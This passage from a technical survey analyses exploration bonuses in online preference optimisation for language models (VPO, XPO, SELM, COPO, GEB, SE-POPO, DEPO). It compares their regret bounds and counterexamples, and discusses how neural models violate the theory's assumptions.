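The shift cancels in a comparison, so substituting the formula into the negative log-likelihood gives the DPO loss:

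$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\Big).$$

Minimising the DPO loss fits the reward and finds the best policy for it in a single step. The developer needs only the probabilities that two language models assign to each response. But the loss contains no optimism, so online DPO is a form of greedy sampling.

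### Value-incentivised preference optimisation

Mei and colleagues combine DPO with the optimistic objective in value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO). Because comparisons can't determine a common shift in rewards, the learner could increase $J^*$ forever by adding a constant to every reward. VPO therefore considers only reward functions whose average is zero under a fixed calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, such as the reference model:

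$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}[r(x,y)]=0.$$

The best achievable value is $J^*(r)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x\log Z_r(x)$. By the formula for the reward, $\beta\log Z_r(x)$ equals $r(x,y)-\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for every response $y$, so it also equals the average of that expression under $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. The average reward is zero there, which leaves

$$J^*(r) = -\beta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

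Dropping the part that doesn't depend on the policy being trained gives the VPO loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{VPO}}(\pi) = \mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\beta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The new term lowers the probability of responses that the calibration policy typically gives. A developer can estimate the term by drawing responses from $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ and evaluating their log-probabilities. In each round, VPO draws both responses from its current policy, obtains a judgement and minimises this loss over all comparisons so far.

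In the earlier example with A, B and C, the learner has found that B is better than A by 1 and has never tested C. With the reference model for calibration and $\beta=0.1$, $J^*$ is 0.43 if C has the default reward of 0, and 3.00 if it has the maximum of 4. The likelihood is the same either way, so VPO gives C a reward of 4, and its next policy answers C almost every time. Rewards need a limit because otherwise the learner could keep raising C's reward without lowering the likelihood, and the loss would have no minimum.

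This calculation assumes that the learner finds the best reward function exactly, whereas developers train by small gradient steps. The derivative of $J^*$ with respect to the reward of a response is $\pi_r(y\mid x)-\pi_{\text{cal}}(y\mid x)$. At the greedy estimate, the policy produces C about once in a million draws, compared with 1% for the reference model, so the derivative is about $-0.01$ and the bonus lowers the estimated reward of C further. A small step would raise the estimate only if it were already above 0.93. A neural network will behave differently from this example because it shares parameters between responses, but the theorem for VPO doesn't cover gradient training.

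### The guarantee for VPO

The theorem assumes linear rewards and weight vectors of length at most $B$. With high probability, regret is at most of order

$$e^{\,2B+B/\beta}\sqrt{K\,d\,T}$$

up to logarithms, where $K$ is the largest ratio $\pi_{\text{cal}}/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. (The printed rate leaves out the size of the reward class. If we include it for a linear class and adjust $\alpha$, the dependence becomes $d\sqrt T$, as for the dueling algorithms.)

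The proof splits the regret of round $t$ into two parts,

$$J^*(r^*)-J(r^*,\pi_t) = \big[J^*(r^*)-J^*(r_t)\big] + \big[J(r_t,\pi_t)-J(r^*,\pi_t)\big].$$

The learner chose $r_t$ over $r^*$, so $r_t$ scores at least as high on the combined objective, and the first part is at most $(\ell(r_t)-\ell(r^*))/\alpha$. A wrong reward function can fit past data slightly better than the true one by chance, but with high probability $\ell(r_t)-\ell(r^*)$ is at most a logarithmic term minus a multiple of the squared errors that $r_t$ makes on past pairs. The second part is the amount by which $r_t$ overvalues the learner's own policy. The elliptical potential lemma bounds this amount in terms of errors under past policies, which the negative squared errors from the first part cancel. The analysis uses the covariance matrix through this lemma, but the algorithm never computes it.

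The exponential factor in the regret bound arises partly because VPO's reward error is measured relative to the calibration policy, while the error its data control is for comparisons between two responses from its own policies. The proof relates the two errors by bounding a probability ratio, as in the analysis of greedy sampling. The ratio is at most $e^{2B/\beta}$ here, and the square root of this bound contributes $e^{B/\beta}$ to the regret bound. The flat parts of the sigmoid contribute another factor of $e^{2B}$.

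### XPO and SELM

Xie and colleagues reached a similar loss in the same month with exploratory preference optimisation (XPO). In each round XPO draws one response $y_t$ from the current policy and another, $\tilde y_t$, from the reference model. After the judgement it computes the next policy as

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_\pi\Big[\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^t\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\Big].$$

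The bonus uses the reference responses that XPO has already drawn for its comparisons, so it needs no extra sampling. Apart from the bonus and the choice of which pair of responses to compare, XPO is the same as online DPO. At the end, the developer uses validation data to pick the best policy from training.

The bonus is optimistic because the optimal policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = r^*(x,y)-V^*(x),$$

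where $V^*(x)$ is the highest value achievable on prompt $x$. Lowering the log-probability of a reference response while the data hold its reward in place amounts to assuming a higher $V^*$. Reusing the compared responses also reduces the problem that C posed for gradient training. The sum directly lowers only responses that the learner has already compared, so if C appears in it, at least one judgement about C is available too.

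Xie and colleagues treat each token as an action. During training, the log-probability ratio of a whole response equals its reward minus the estimated value of the prompt, plus a sum of Bellman errors. These errors measure how much the policy's implied value estimates disagree from one token to the next, and they are zero for the optimal policy. The analysis controls them for any task in which each action has a single possible result, and it allows general function classes, so the reward doesn't have to be linear. Xie and colleagues state that, under standard conditions on how hard the problem is to explore, XPO finds a near-optimal policy from a limited number of comparisons, however poorly the reference model covers good responses, and that this number has no factor exponential in $1/\beta$, unlike the bound for VPO.

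The third proposal from May 2024 is SELM (self-exploring language models), by Zhang, Yu and colleagues. Its implemented loss adds $\alpha\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\log\pi(y\mid x)$ to the DPO loss, the same kind of bonus as in XPO. Xie and colleagues point out that SELM has no guarantee on how many comparisons it needs.

### Counting responses instead

In VPO, XPO and SELM, the added term doesn't measure how often the learner has tested a response. The data affect training only through the DPO loss, which resists changes to well-tested rewards. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* that exploration should depend on confidence in the reward model, and propose count-based online preference optimisation (COPO).

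Their theory starts from a linear reward and the usual confidence ellipsoid. The highest value of a policy over all weight vectors in the ellipsoid is

$$\big\langle\hat\theta,\phi(\pi)\big\rangle-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\xi\,\|\phi(\pi)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},$$

where $\phi(\pi)$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses and $\xi$ is the confidence radius. A learner that maximises this expression in every round has regret of order $d\sqrt T/\kappa$ up to logarithms, where $\kappa$ is the slope constant. The bound has no factor of the form $e^{1/\beta}$.

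Computing $\Sigma$ for a network is the original difficulty, so COPO replaces the last term. If every prompt–response pair has its own feature and $N(x,y)$ counts its appearances in the data, the uncertainty of a single response is $1/\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}$. COPO minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)-\alpha\,\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac1{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}}\Big].$$

A language model almost never writes the same long response twice, so exact counts would nearly always be zero. COPO instead estimates counts with the coin-flip method that Lobel and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each time a response enters the data, the method attaches random labels of $+1$ or $-1$ and trains a small network to predict them. For a response seen $N$ times, the best prediction is the average of its labels, which typically has size $1/\sqrt N$. The network's output thus has a typical size of about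 0.5 after four appearances and 0.1 after 100. For a new response, the output depends on how similar the response is to those already in the data.

Counts only approximate the ellipsoid. Bai and colleagues state the step between them as an equality, but when a policy spreads its probability over several responses, the average count bonus is only an upper bound on $\|\phi(\pi)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$. A response's count also doesn't reflect which responses it was compared with. Comparing a response with itself 50 times raises its count by 100, though the judges have provided no information and $\Sigma$ hasn't changed. COPO also averages the bonus over its own policy, so the bonus for a response that the policy produces once in a million draws is scaled down by a factor of about a million, which makes it too small to matter.

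| Method | Added to the DPO loss | Pair compared | Guarantee | Needs a linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPO | $\alpha\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{cal}}}\log\pi$ | Two responses from the current policy | Regret of order $\sqrt T$, with a factor $e^{2B+B/\beta}$ | Yes |
| XPO | $\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i)$ | One from the current policy, one from the reference model | Near-optimal policy from a limited number of comparisons | No |
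| SELM | $\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\log\pi$ | As for XPO, in Li and Yan's analysis | None on the number of comparisons | No theorem |
| COPO | $-\alpha\,\mathbb E_\pi[1/\sqrt{N+\lambda}]$ | New responses from the current policy | Regret of order $d\sqrt T/\kappa$, for the version with the ellipsoid | Yes |

### Whether the bonus is optimistic at all

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the theory behind such bonuses fails under a KL penalty. They propose a test for optimism that doesn't involve estimating uncertainty. Let $\pi_s$ stand for the mixture of policies that generated the data so far. A bonus $L$, which the learner maximises, is optimistic if

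$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\pi_s(y\mid x)}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial\pi(y\mid x)}\right)<0.$$

The inner derivative measures how strongly the bonus pushes the probability of $y$. The condition requires a stronger push for responses that earlier policies rarely produced. Nobody can compute $\pi_s$ for a language model, so the paper uses the reference model instead.

The bonus $L=J^*(r)$ fails this test. The DPO formula splits a reward function into a policy and a shift $\beta\log Z(x)$ for each prompt. The likelihood depends only on the policy, while $J^*(r)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x\log Z(x)$ depends only on the shift. A learner that can choose the two independently will increase the shift and leave the policy exactly as it would be without a bonus. The paper finds that for some other penalties, the bonus pulls the policy toward $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With a forward KL penalty, for example, the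 bonus becomes $\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is highest when the two policies are equal.

The algebra is correct, but it describes a learner without VPO's calibration. Suppose rewards must average zero under the reference model. The reference model then has value zero for every $r$, because its average reward and its penalty are both zero. So $J^*(r)$ is at least zero, and equals zero only if the reference model is already optimal for $r$. Maximising $J^*(r)$ therefore favours rewards whose best policy differs from the reference model, whichever divergence the penalty uses. Li and colleagues agree that the losses VPO, XPO and SELM implement are optimistic by their test. Their objection therefore applies to the formula $\max_\pi J$ without calibration, not to the implemented losses.

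Their repair, the general exploratory bonus (GEB), lets the reward inside $J^*$ depend on the reference model in a way that cancels the pull towards it. Under a KL penalty the result simplifies to

$$L = \beta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u(x,y)\big]$$

up to a constant. If $u$ depends only on $\pi(y\mid x)$, it passes the test whenever it is greater than 1 and falls as $\pi(y\mid x)$ rises. Choosing $u=1-\log\pi$ gives the bonus of XPO and SELM. The paper also proposes $u=2-\pi$, $u=1/\pi$ and a version with an inverse hyperbolic tangent, and gives corresponding formulas for the Hellinger distance and forward KL, where the older implementations don't apply.

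Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee exploration, because it compares responses that the current model produces equally often and doesn't account for the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the bonus is $1/\pi$ and the gap between A and B is fixed at its estimate. The bonus is then highest when C has the lowest reward allowed, because $1/\pi$ is very large for a response with almost no probability. The learner would therefore abandon C without ever trying it. GEB's implementation avoids this particular failure by averaging the bonus only over responses that lost a comparison, since C has never been in one. However, this average differs from the one in the theorem.

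### Drawing the wrong pair

Li and Yan accept that VPO's bonus is optimistic but object to the comparisons it makes. Their example has one prompt and three responses. Response $a_0$ has reward 1, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ have reward 0. The reference model and the first policy are uniform. The calibration policy gives $a_1$ and $a_2$ probability $p<1/4$ each and the rest to $a_0$. The learner knows that rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$.

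1. With probability $(2/3)^2=4/9$, the first pair doesn't contain $a_0$.
2. The data then contain no information about $a_0$. VPO looks for a reward function under which some policy does much better than the calibration policy. Since that policy mostly answers $a_0$, the best choice sets the reward of $a_0$ to 0 and gives $a_1$, $a_2$ or both the maximum $r_{\max}$.
3. The next policy produces $a_0$ with probability at most $1/(2+e^{r_{\max}/\beta})$. It draws both responses of the next pair, so it almost certainly compares $a_1$ and $a_2$ again, and step 2 repeats.

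If $r_{\max}/\beta\ge3$, then for every $\alpha$, with probability at least $4/(9e)$ (about 16%), every policy after the first stays at least $1/2$ below the optimum for up to $\tfrac12e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds. With $r_{\max}=2$ and $\beta=0.1$, that is about 243 million rounds. During these rounds, VPO compares $a_1$ and $a_2$ with each other, even though how they compare with $a_0$ is highly uncertain.

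The same problem can arise without this example's unusual calibration policy, which already favours the best response. Suppose $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ is the uniform reference model and the first comparison is between $a_1$ and $a_2$, which happens with probability 2/9. Giving the winner reward $r_{\max}$ and the other two responses 0 then maximises both the likelihood and $J^*$. The next policy draws the winner almost every time and compares it with itself, which again lasts for on the order of $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds. An upper confidence bound algorithm for ordinary bandits would detect the error after a few rounds, because it observes the reward of the option it plays.

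### How the lower bound fits with the $\sqrt T$ theorem

A loss of at least 1/2 in every round means regret proportional to $T$, which seems to contradict VPO's bound of order $\sqrt T$. The constant in the theorem resolves the conflict. Rewards between $-B$ and $B$ have a range of $r_{\max}=2B$, so the factor $e^{2B+B/\beta}$ is $e^{r_{\max}+r_{\max}/(2\beta)}$. At the end of the bad period, where $T=\tfrac12e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$, the two results give

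$$\tfrac14\,e^{r_{\max}/\beta}\;\lesssim\;\mathrm{Regret}(T)\;\lesssim\;\tfrac1{\sqrt2}\,e^{r_{\max}}\,e^{r_{\max}/\beta},$$

leaving out $K$, $d$ and logarithms on the right. Both contain the same exponential in $1/\beta$, and they differ only by a constant and a factor $e^{r_{\max}}$.

With $r_{\max}=2$ and $\beta=0.1$, the theorem allows an average loss of about 10 per round after 243 million rounds, which is five times the range of rewards. The bound on the average loss drops to 1/2 only after about 100 billion rounds. The $\sqrt T$ rate is therefore correct, but it describes a learner that is already past the early period of high loss. Li and Yan's example also shows that the exponential factor comes from VPO itself, so a sharper proof for the same algorithm could not remove it.

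### A fixed opponent can fail too

A natural correction is to draw the second response from the calibration policy, so that the comparisons test the differences the bonus depends on. XPO does this, using the reference model as the calibration policy. In the first example, with calibration on $a_0$, the learner would compare $a_1$ or $a_2$ with $a_0$ in most rounds and soon find that $a_0$ wins more often.

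Li and Yan construct a second example against this rule. The rewards are 0 for $a_0$, $r_{\max}$ for $a_1$ and $r_{\max}-2$ for $a_2$. The reference model gives $a_1$ and $a_2$ probability $1/M$ each, with $M\ge4$, so it almost always answers $a_0$ when $M$ is large. Whether the learner answers $a_1$ or $a_2$, its response then nearly always faces $a_0$ and beats it. The learner can tell from these outcomes that both are much better than $a_0$ but can hardly tell them apart, so it gives both the maximum reward and equal probability.

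For $\beta\le1$ and $M\le e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$, the loss is at least 0.01 for up to $\min(M,\tfrac12e^{r_{\max}})$ rounds, with probability at least 1/64. This lower bound is small, but the actual loss in those rounds can be close to 1, because half of the responses are worse than the best by 2. With $r_{\max}=10$, $M=10{,}000$ and $\beta=0.1$, the loss is about 0.93 for 10,000 rounds. A few dozen direct comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ would be enough to tell which is better.

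This bound is consistent with the claim that XPO avoids a factor exponential in $1/\beta$, because for fixed $r_{\max}$ and $M$ the bad period doesn't get longer as $\beta$ falls. The period's limit of $\tfrac12e^{r_{\max}}$ comes from one-sided preferences, since a comparison with an opponent that almost always loses gives almost no information.

### Comparing successive policies

Li and Yan's remedy lets the opponent improve along with the learner. In round $t$ their algorithm takes three steps.

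1. It draws one response from the previous policy $\pi_{t-1}$ and one from the current policy $\pi_t$, and asks a judge to compare them.
2. It fits a new reward function with the current policy as the calibration policy:
$$r_{t+1}=\arg\max_r\Big[\ell(r)+\alpha_t\big(J^*(r)-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_t}[r(y)]\big)\Big].$$
3. It takes the Gibbs policy for $r_{t+1}$ as $\pi_{t+1}$.

The bonus now measures how much another policy might improve on the current one, and the next comparison tests that difference. In the first example, a learner that has settled on $a_1$ and $a_2$ gets the largest bonus by assigning a high reward to $a_0$. The next policy draws $a_0$, and its opponent comes from the policy that favoured $a_1$ and $a_2$. In the second example, the opponent soon stops answering $a_0$, and the judges start to compare $a_1$ with $a_2$.

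The regret bound depends on how far the reference model disagrees with people. Li and Yan define a human-preference policy proportional to $e^{r^*}$. They assume that if this policy favours one response over another by a factor of at least $\tau$, the reference model gives the better response at least $1/M$ times the probability of the worse one. For $A$ possible responses, regret is then at most

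$$\big(\tau+M^\beta\,T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}\big)\cdot\mathrm{poly}(A,r_{\max},\log T).$$

The regret bound is not exponential in $r_{\max}$ or $1/\beta$. A poor reference model increases the bound only a little when the penalty is weak, since $M=10{,}000$ contributes a factor of 2.5 at $\beta=0.1$ and 1.2 at $\beta=0.02$. The tradeoff is a slightly slower rate, with regret growing like $T^{0.505}$ at $\beta=0.02$, $T^{0.52}$ at $\beta=0.1$ and $T^{0.67}$ at $\beta=1$.

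Li and Yan conjecture that any algorithm without exponential factors must accept a slower rate that depends on $\beta$. The comparison version of KL-UCB limits how broadly this can hold, because it achieves a rate of $\sqrt T$ or better with no factor exponential in $1/\beta$. However, its analysis keeps rewards within a fixed range, so the dependence on $r_{\max}$ remains open. It also computes an explicit bonus for every response, which these training objectives were designed to avoid.

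The theorem covers a bandit with no prompts, in which every response has its own unrelated reward. Its general form contains a term of order $r_{\max}A^2\sqrt{T\log T}$, which is too large to be useful when the number of responses $A$ is $10^{470}$. A version for linear rewards would have to replace $A$ with the number of features $d$. Li and Yan leave the extension to prompts for future work. Developers could still use the sampling rule, since it only requires keeping the previous version of the model and drawing one response from it.

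## The cost of one-sided preferences

A response whose reward is higher by 5 wins 99.3% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 10 wins 99.995%. The chance of winning 100 comparisons out of 100 is 51% if the gap is 5 and 99.5% if it is 10, so when a response wins all 100, the judges' choices are hardly any evidence about which gap is correct. The sigmoid is nearly flat at such gaps, so large changes in reward barely change the probability of winning.

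### How the slope enters the bounds

The dueling algorithms need about $d^2/(\kappa^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons, where $\kappa$ is the slope of the sigmoid at the largest possible reward difference.

| Reward difference | Better response wins | Slope | $1/\kappa^2$ | Comparisons needed to measure the difference with a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 26 | 20 |
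| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 22,600 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | $4.9\times10^8$ | 88,000 |

With 10 features and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is about 260,000 comparisons if rewards differ by at most 1. It rises to about 226 million if they differ by up to 5, and 4.9 trillion if they differ by up to 10.

Rescaling the rewards doesn't avoid this problem, because the Bradley–Terry model fixes their unit: a difference of 1 always means that the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance of winning. Some theorems assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no response can beat another more than 73% of the time, however bad the other one is. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* makes this assumption and concentrates on how regret grows with $T$.

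Questions with a correct answer violate this restriction most clearly. If a judge prefers the right answer to a wrong one 99% of the time, the reward gap is 4.6 and $1/\kappa^2$ is about 10,000. If the judge errs only once in 10,000 comparisons, the gap is 9.2 and $1/\kappa^2$ is about $10^8$. The bound gets 10,000 times worse because the judge is more reliable, even though a single comparison between a right and a wrong answer then almost always identifies the right one.

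One-sided preferences are a problem when responses differ in more than correctness. Suppose a clear correct solution has reward 10, a confusing correct solution has reward 9, and a wrong answer has reward 0. To measure the difference between the two correct solutions with a standard error of 0.5, the learner needs about 20 direct comparisons. If it compares each of them only with the wrong answer, it needs about 241,000 comparisons in total, because the clear solution loses only about 4.5 of every 100,000 comparisons and the confusing one about 12.3.

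### Loose proofs and weak opponents

Part of the factor $1/\kappa^2$ comes from the proof, since the number of comparisons in the last column of the table grows only like $1/\kappa$. The standard proof combines the flattest slope with the noise of an evenly split comparison, which can't occur together. The slope-weighted matrix corrects this, and the one-pass estimator's radius of order $\sqrt{d/\kappa}$ reduces the count to about $d^2/(\kappa\varepsilon^2)$. At a difference of 10, the factor falls from $4.9\times10^8$ to about 22,000.

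The slope constant also describes the worst pair the learner could compare. If the learner mostly compares responses of similar quality, the relevant slopes are near 0.25, and an analysis that uses the actual slopes can take advantage of this.

A learner that keeps comparing its responses with a much weaker opponent gains little from each comparison, because the outcome is almost certain. Better analysis cannot fix this, and Li and Yan's lower bound for a fixed opponent, which is exponential in the reward range, applies here. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, identify the same problem in methods that always draw the second response from the reference model. Their algorithm, SE-POPO (self-exploring preference-incentive online preference optimisation), improves the opponent as learning proceeds. It addresses a question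 that Xie and colleagues left open, whether any practical online method can avoid exponential dependence on the reward range.

### Measuring regret in win probability

SE-POPO first replaces lost reward with lost win probability. Let $\pi_{\text{sam}}$ be the opponent's policy and $\pi^*$ the policy that always gives the best response, without a KL penalty. Preference regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\text{pref}}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb E\big[P(y^*\succ y')-P(y_t\succ y')\big],\qquad y^*\sim\pi^*,\;y_t\sim\pi_t,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{sam}}.$$

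A subroutine called POPO keeps this regret small against a fixed opponent. In each round it takes three steps.

1. It draws one response from its current policy and one from the opponent, and asks a judge to compare them.
2. It chooses the reward function that maximises $\ell(r)+\alpha G(r)$, where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood and $G(r)$ is the probability, according to $r$, that the Gibbs policy for $r$ beats the opponent.
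3. It takes that Gibbs policy as its next policy.

After $T$ rounds, POPO outputs a policy picked at random from those it has used. It has the same structure as VPO, but its bonus $G$ can't exceed 1. Raising a response's reward lead over the opponent from 5 to 10 adds 5 to its reward but only 0.007 to its win probability, so POPO gains little from assuming extreme rewards.

The theorem assumes that win probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of the prompt and the two responses. For a class of $N$ reward functions, preference regret is then at most of order

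$$\sqrt{dT\log N}+\beta\,T\,C_{\text{KL}}$$

up to logarithms in $T$, where $C_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence of $\pi^*$ from the reference model. (The printed formula for $\alpha$ is upside down. The proof needs a weight that grows like $\sqrt T$.) The slope constant doesn't appear because the likelihood controls errors in win probability, and the regret is also in win probability. The proof never has to convert a small change in probability into a large change in reward.

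The bonus requires new responses from the policy during training, which Chen and colleagues found too slow for language models. They therefore replace it with

$$\mathbb E_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{sam}}}\Big[\sigma\Big(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\Big)\Big],$$

which a developer can compute from the opponent's responses. It rewards the policy for making those responses less likely. The replacement changes the bonus by at most $\beta/2$ times a KL divergence, so the regret bound keeps its form when $\beta$ is small.

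### Improving the opponent in stages

Low preference regret doesn't guarantee a good policy. Against the wrong answer in the example, the confusing solution wins only 0.008 percentage points less often than the clear one, although its reward is lower by 1. To convert win probability back to reward, the learner needs a better opponent. Chen and colleagues prove that if $y$ leads the opponent's response $y'$ by at most 1, then

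$$r^*(y^*)-r^*(y)\;\le\;20\,r_{\max}\big[P(y^*\succ y')-P(y\succ y')\big],$$

where $y^*$ is the best response and $r_{\max}\ge1$ is the reward range. The condition keeps $y$ on the steep part of the sigmoid. If $y^*$ is far ahead of both, its win probability is higher than that of $y$ by at least 0.05, and the factor $r_{\max}$ covers the largest reward that such a difference could hide.

SE-POPO finds a suitable opponent by running POPO repeatedly. The reference model is the first opponent, and each stage's output becomes the next stage's opponent. Even a weak opponent is useful at first, because when the best response almost always beats it, a learner with low preference regret must also beat it most of the time, which guarantees some improvement in reward.

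Suppose rewards range from 0 to 10, the reference model's responses have reward 0, and each stage ends with a response whose win rate is 5 percentage points below the best possible.

| Stage | Opponent's reward | Best response wins | Learner's response wins | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.995% | 94.995% | 2.9 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 99.9% | 94.9% | 5.9 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 8.5 |
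| 4 | 8.5 | 81.4% | 76.4% | 9.7 |

Four stages of moderate accuracy reduce the loss to 0.3. To reach the same loss against the reference model alone, the learner would have to come within 0.0016 percentage points of the best win rate.

The proof relies on an improvement of only 1 per stage, so it uses $\lceil r_{\max}\rceil$ stages. In each one, some responses may fail to improve, and these failures accumulate. With $T$ comparisons per stage, the final policy's loss is of order $r_{\max}^3\sqrt{d\log N/T}$, provided $\beta$ is small enough. Setting the loss to $\varepsilon$ and adding up the stages gives

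$$\frac{d\,r_{\max}^7\log N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons, up to logarithms.

### What the polynomial bound covers

The seventh power is large at realistic reward ranges. It is smaller than $1/\kappa^2$ only when rewards differ by about 7 or more, and smaller than $1/\kappa$ only when they differ by about 22 or more. At a range of 10, the factors are $10^7$ for SE-POPO, $4.9\times10^8$ for the standard dueling analysis and 22,000 for the slope-weighted one. SE-POPO's bound is therefore smaller than the slope-weighted one only at ranges where the best response would lose to the worst about once in several billion comparisons. But the slope-weighted bound applies to algorithms that compute an explicit exploration bonus, while SE-POPO trains a policy directly.

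The theorem's requirement that $\beta$ shrink faster than $1/\sqrt T$ is also restrictive. The theorem drops the term $\beta r_{\max}^3C_{\text{KL}}$. If the reference model produces the best response once in 10,000 draws, $C_{\text{KL}}$ is 9.2. With $\beta=0.02$ and a reward range of $r_{\max}=10$, the dropped term is about 184, ignoring its constant, while no policy can lose more than 10.

A more serious problem is that the theorem requires *win probabilities* to be linear in known features, which excludes the Bradley–Terry model with linear rewards, as it did for PbOP. Chen and colleagues extend the theorem to general preference models by replacing $d$ with a coefficient similar to the eluder dimension. However, they don't bound that coefficient for linear rewards, and a bound like the one for PbOP would reintroduce the exponential dependence. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether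 SE-POPO avoids this dependence when rewards are linear.

Li and Yan give better evidence that a polynomial rate is possible with the sigmoid itself. Without a KL penalty, their algorithm, which also updates its opponent, has regret of order

$$\big(A^{3/2}r_{\max}^{3/2}+A^2r_{\max}\big)\sqrt T$$

for $A$ responses with unrelated rewards. The number of comparisons then grows at most like $r_{\max}^3$. Their proof uses the fact that a learner rarely needs to measure a large gap precisely. Once it knows that one response is much better than another, its policy stops producing the worse one, so the pair seldom appears again. Unlike SE-POPO's guarantee, this one also limits the losses during learning, whereas SE-POPO may show users poor responses throughout its early stages.

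### Data-dependent exploration

POPO's bonus doesn't directly measure which comparisons the learner has already made. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues added such a measure in DEPO (data-dependent exploration for preference optimisation). They assume linear rewards and compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma_t$ of past feature differences. Their bonus is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{sam}}}\Big[\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}+R_t\|z\|_{\Sigma_t^{-1}}\Big)\Big],$$

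where $z=\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')$ and $R_t$ is the confidence radius. In the earlier example with $a$, $b$ and $c$, the estimated probability of beating $c$ is 64% for $a$ and 62% for $b$. With a radius of 1, the optimistic probabilities are 67% for $a$ and 72% for $b$, so the bonus favours the response with fewer comparisons. DEPO also replaces its opponent with the current policy at regular intervals.

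Let $S$ bound the length of $\theta^*$. Feature differences have length at most 1, so $S$ also bounds the reward differences. The theorem gives preference regret of order

$$\sqrt T\log N+e^{O(S)}\,d\sqrt T$$

up to logarithms. The exponential is back because the radius has to bound errors in reward, which requires dividing by $\kappa$. If we take $e^{O(S)}$ to be just $1/\kappa$, with 10 features and $S=5$, the second term stays above the trivial limit of 1 per round for about 2.3 million rounds. Zhang and colleagues also don't convert preference regret back into reward regret.

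Their main theoretical claim concerns tasks in which the comparisons cover all feature directions. If the average of $zz^\top$ is at least $\gamma I$ in every round, they replace the second term with

$$e^{O(S)}\sqrt d\,\Big(\sqrt{T/\gamma}+1/\gamma^2\Big)$$

and describe this as an improvement. However, the trace of $zz^\top$ is the squared length of $z$, which is at most 1, so $\gamma$ can't exceed $1/d$. The new term is therefore at least of order $d\sqrt T$, the same as the old one, even with perfectly even coverage. It can improve the bound only by constants and logarithms, and uneven coverage makes it worse.

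The implementation also weakens the data-dependent part. To avoid sampling new responses, it evaluates the bonus on past pairs, where the uncertainty term no longer depends on the policy being trained. The term can then affect training only by moving the bonus to a slightly different point on the sigmoid. Zhang and colleagues scale the term to about 0.02 for a typical pair, which changes the sigmoid's slope at that point, and therefore how strongly the bonus pushes the policy, by at most about 2%.

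## Which assumptions fail for neural language models

The proofs behind optimistic exploration assume fixed features, a reward class that contains the true reward, a small number of uncertain directions, and a learner that can search all possible responses. They also assume raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model and keep answering new questions throughout training. Neural language models and their human raters violate each of these assumptions to some degree. In most cases a weaker guarantee still holds, but it usually involves a permanent loss or requires far more resources.

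### Features that change during training

When developers train the whole network instead of only its last layer, every update changes the feature difference of a pair, so the covariance matrix becomes outdated.

Even a reward network with only two weights, $r(x) = w_1w_2x$, has features that change during training. Its gradient with respect to the weights, $(w_2x, w_1x)$, acts as its feature vector. At weights $(1,1)$, two responses that differ by 1 in $x$ have the feature difference $(1,1)$. If training moves the weights to $(3,2)$, the same pair has the difference $(2,3)$. With $\lambda=1$, a matrix built from the old differences gives this pair an uncertainty that never falls below 0.7, however often judges have compared it. An update can also move an untested pair into a direction that has low uncertainty under the old matrix. This error does more harm because the learner then stops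 exploring the pair.

Neural-tangent-kernel analyses deal with this by studying networks so wide that their features barely move. They replace the network by its linear approximation around the initial weights $w_0$:

$$r(x,y;w) \approx r(x,y;w_0) + \langle\nabla_w r(x,y;w_0),\,w-w_0\rangle.$$

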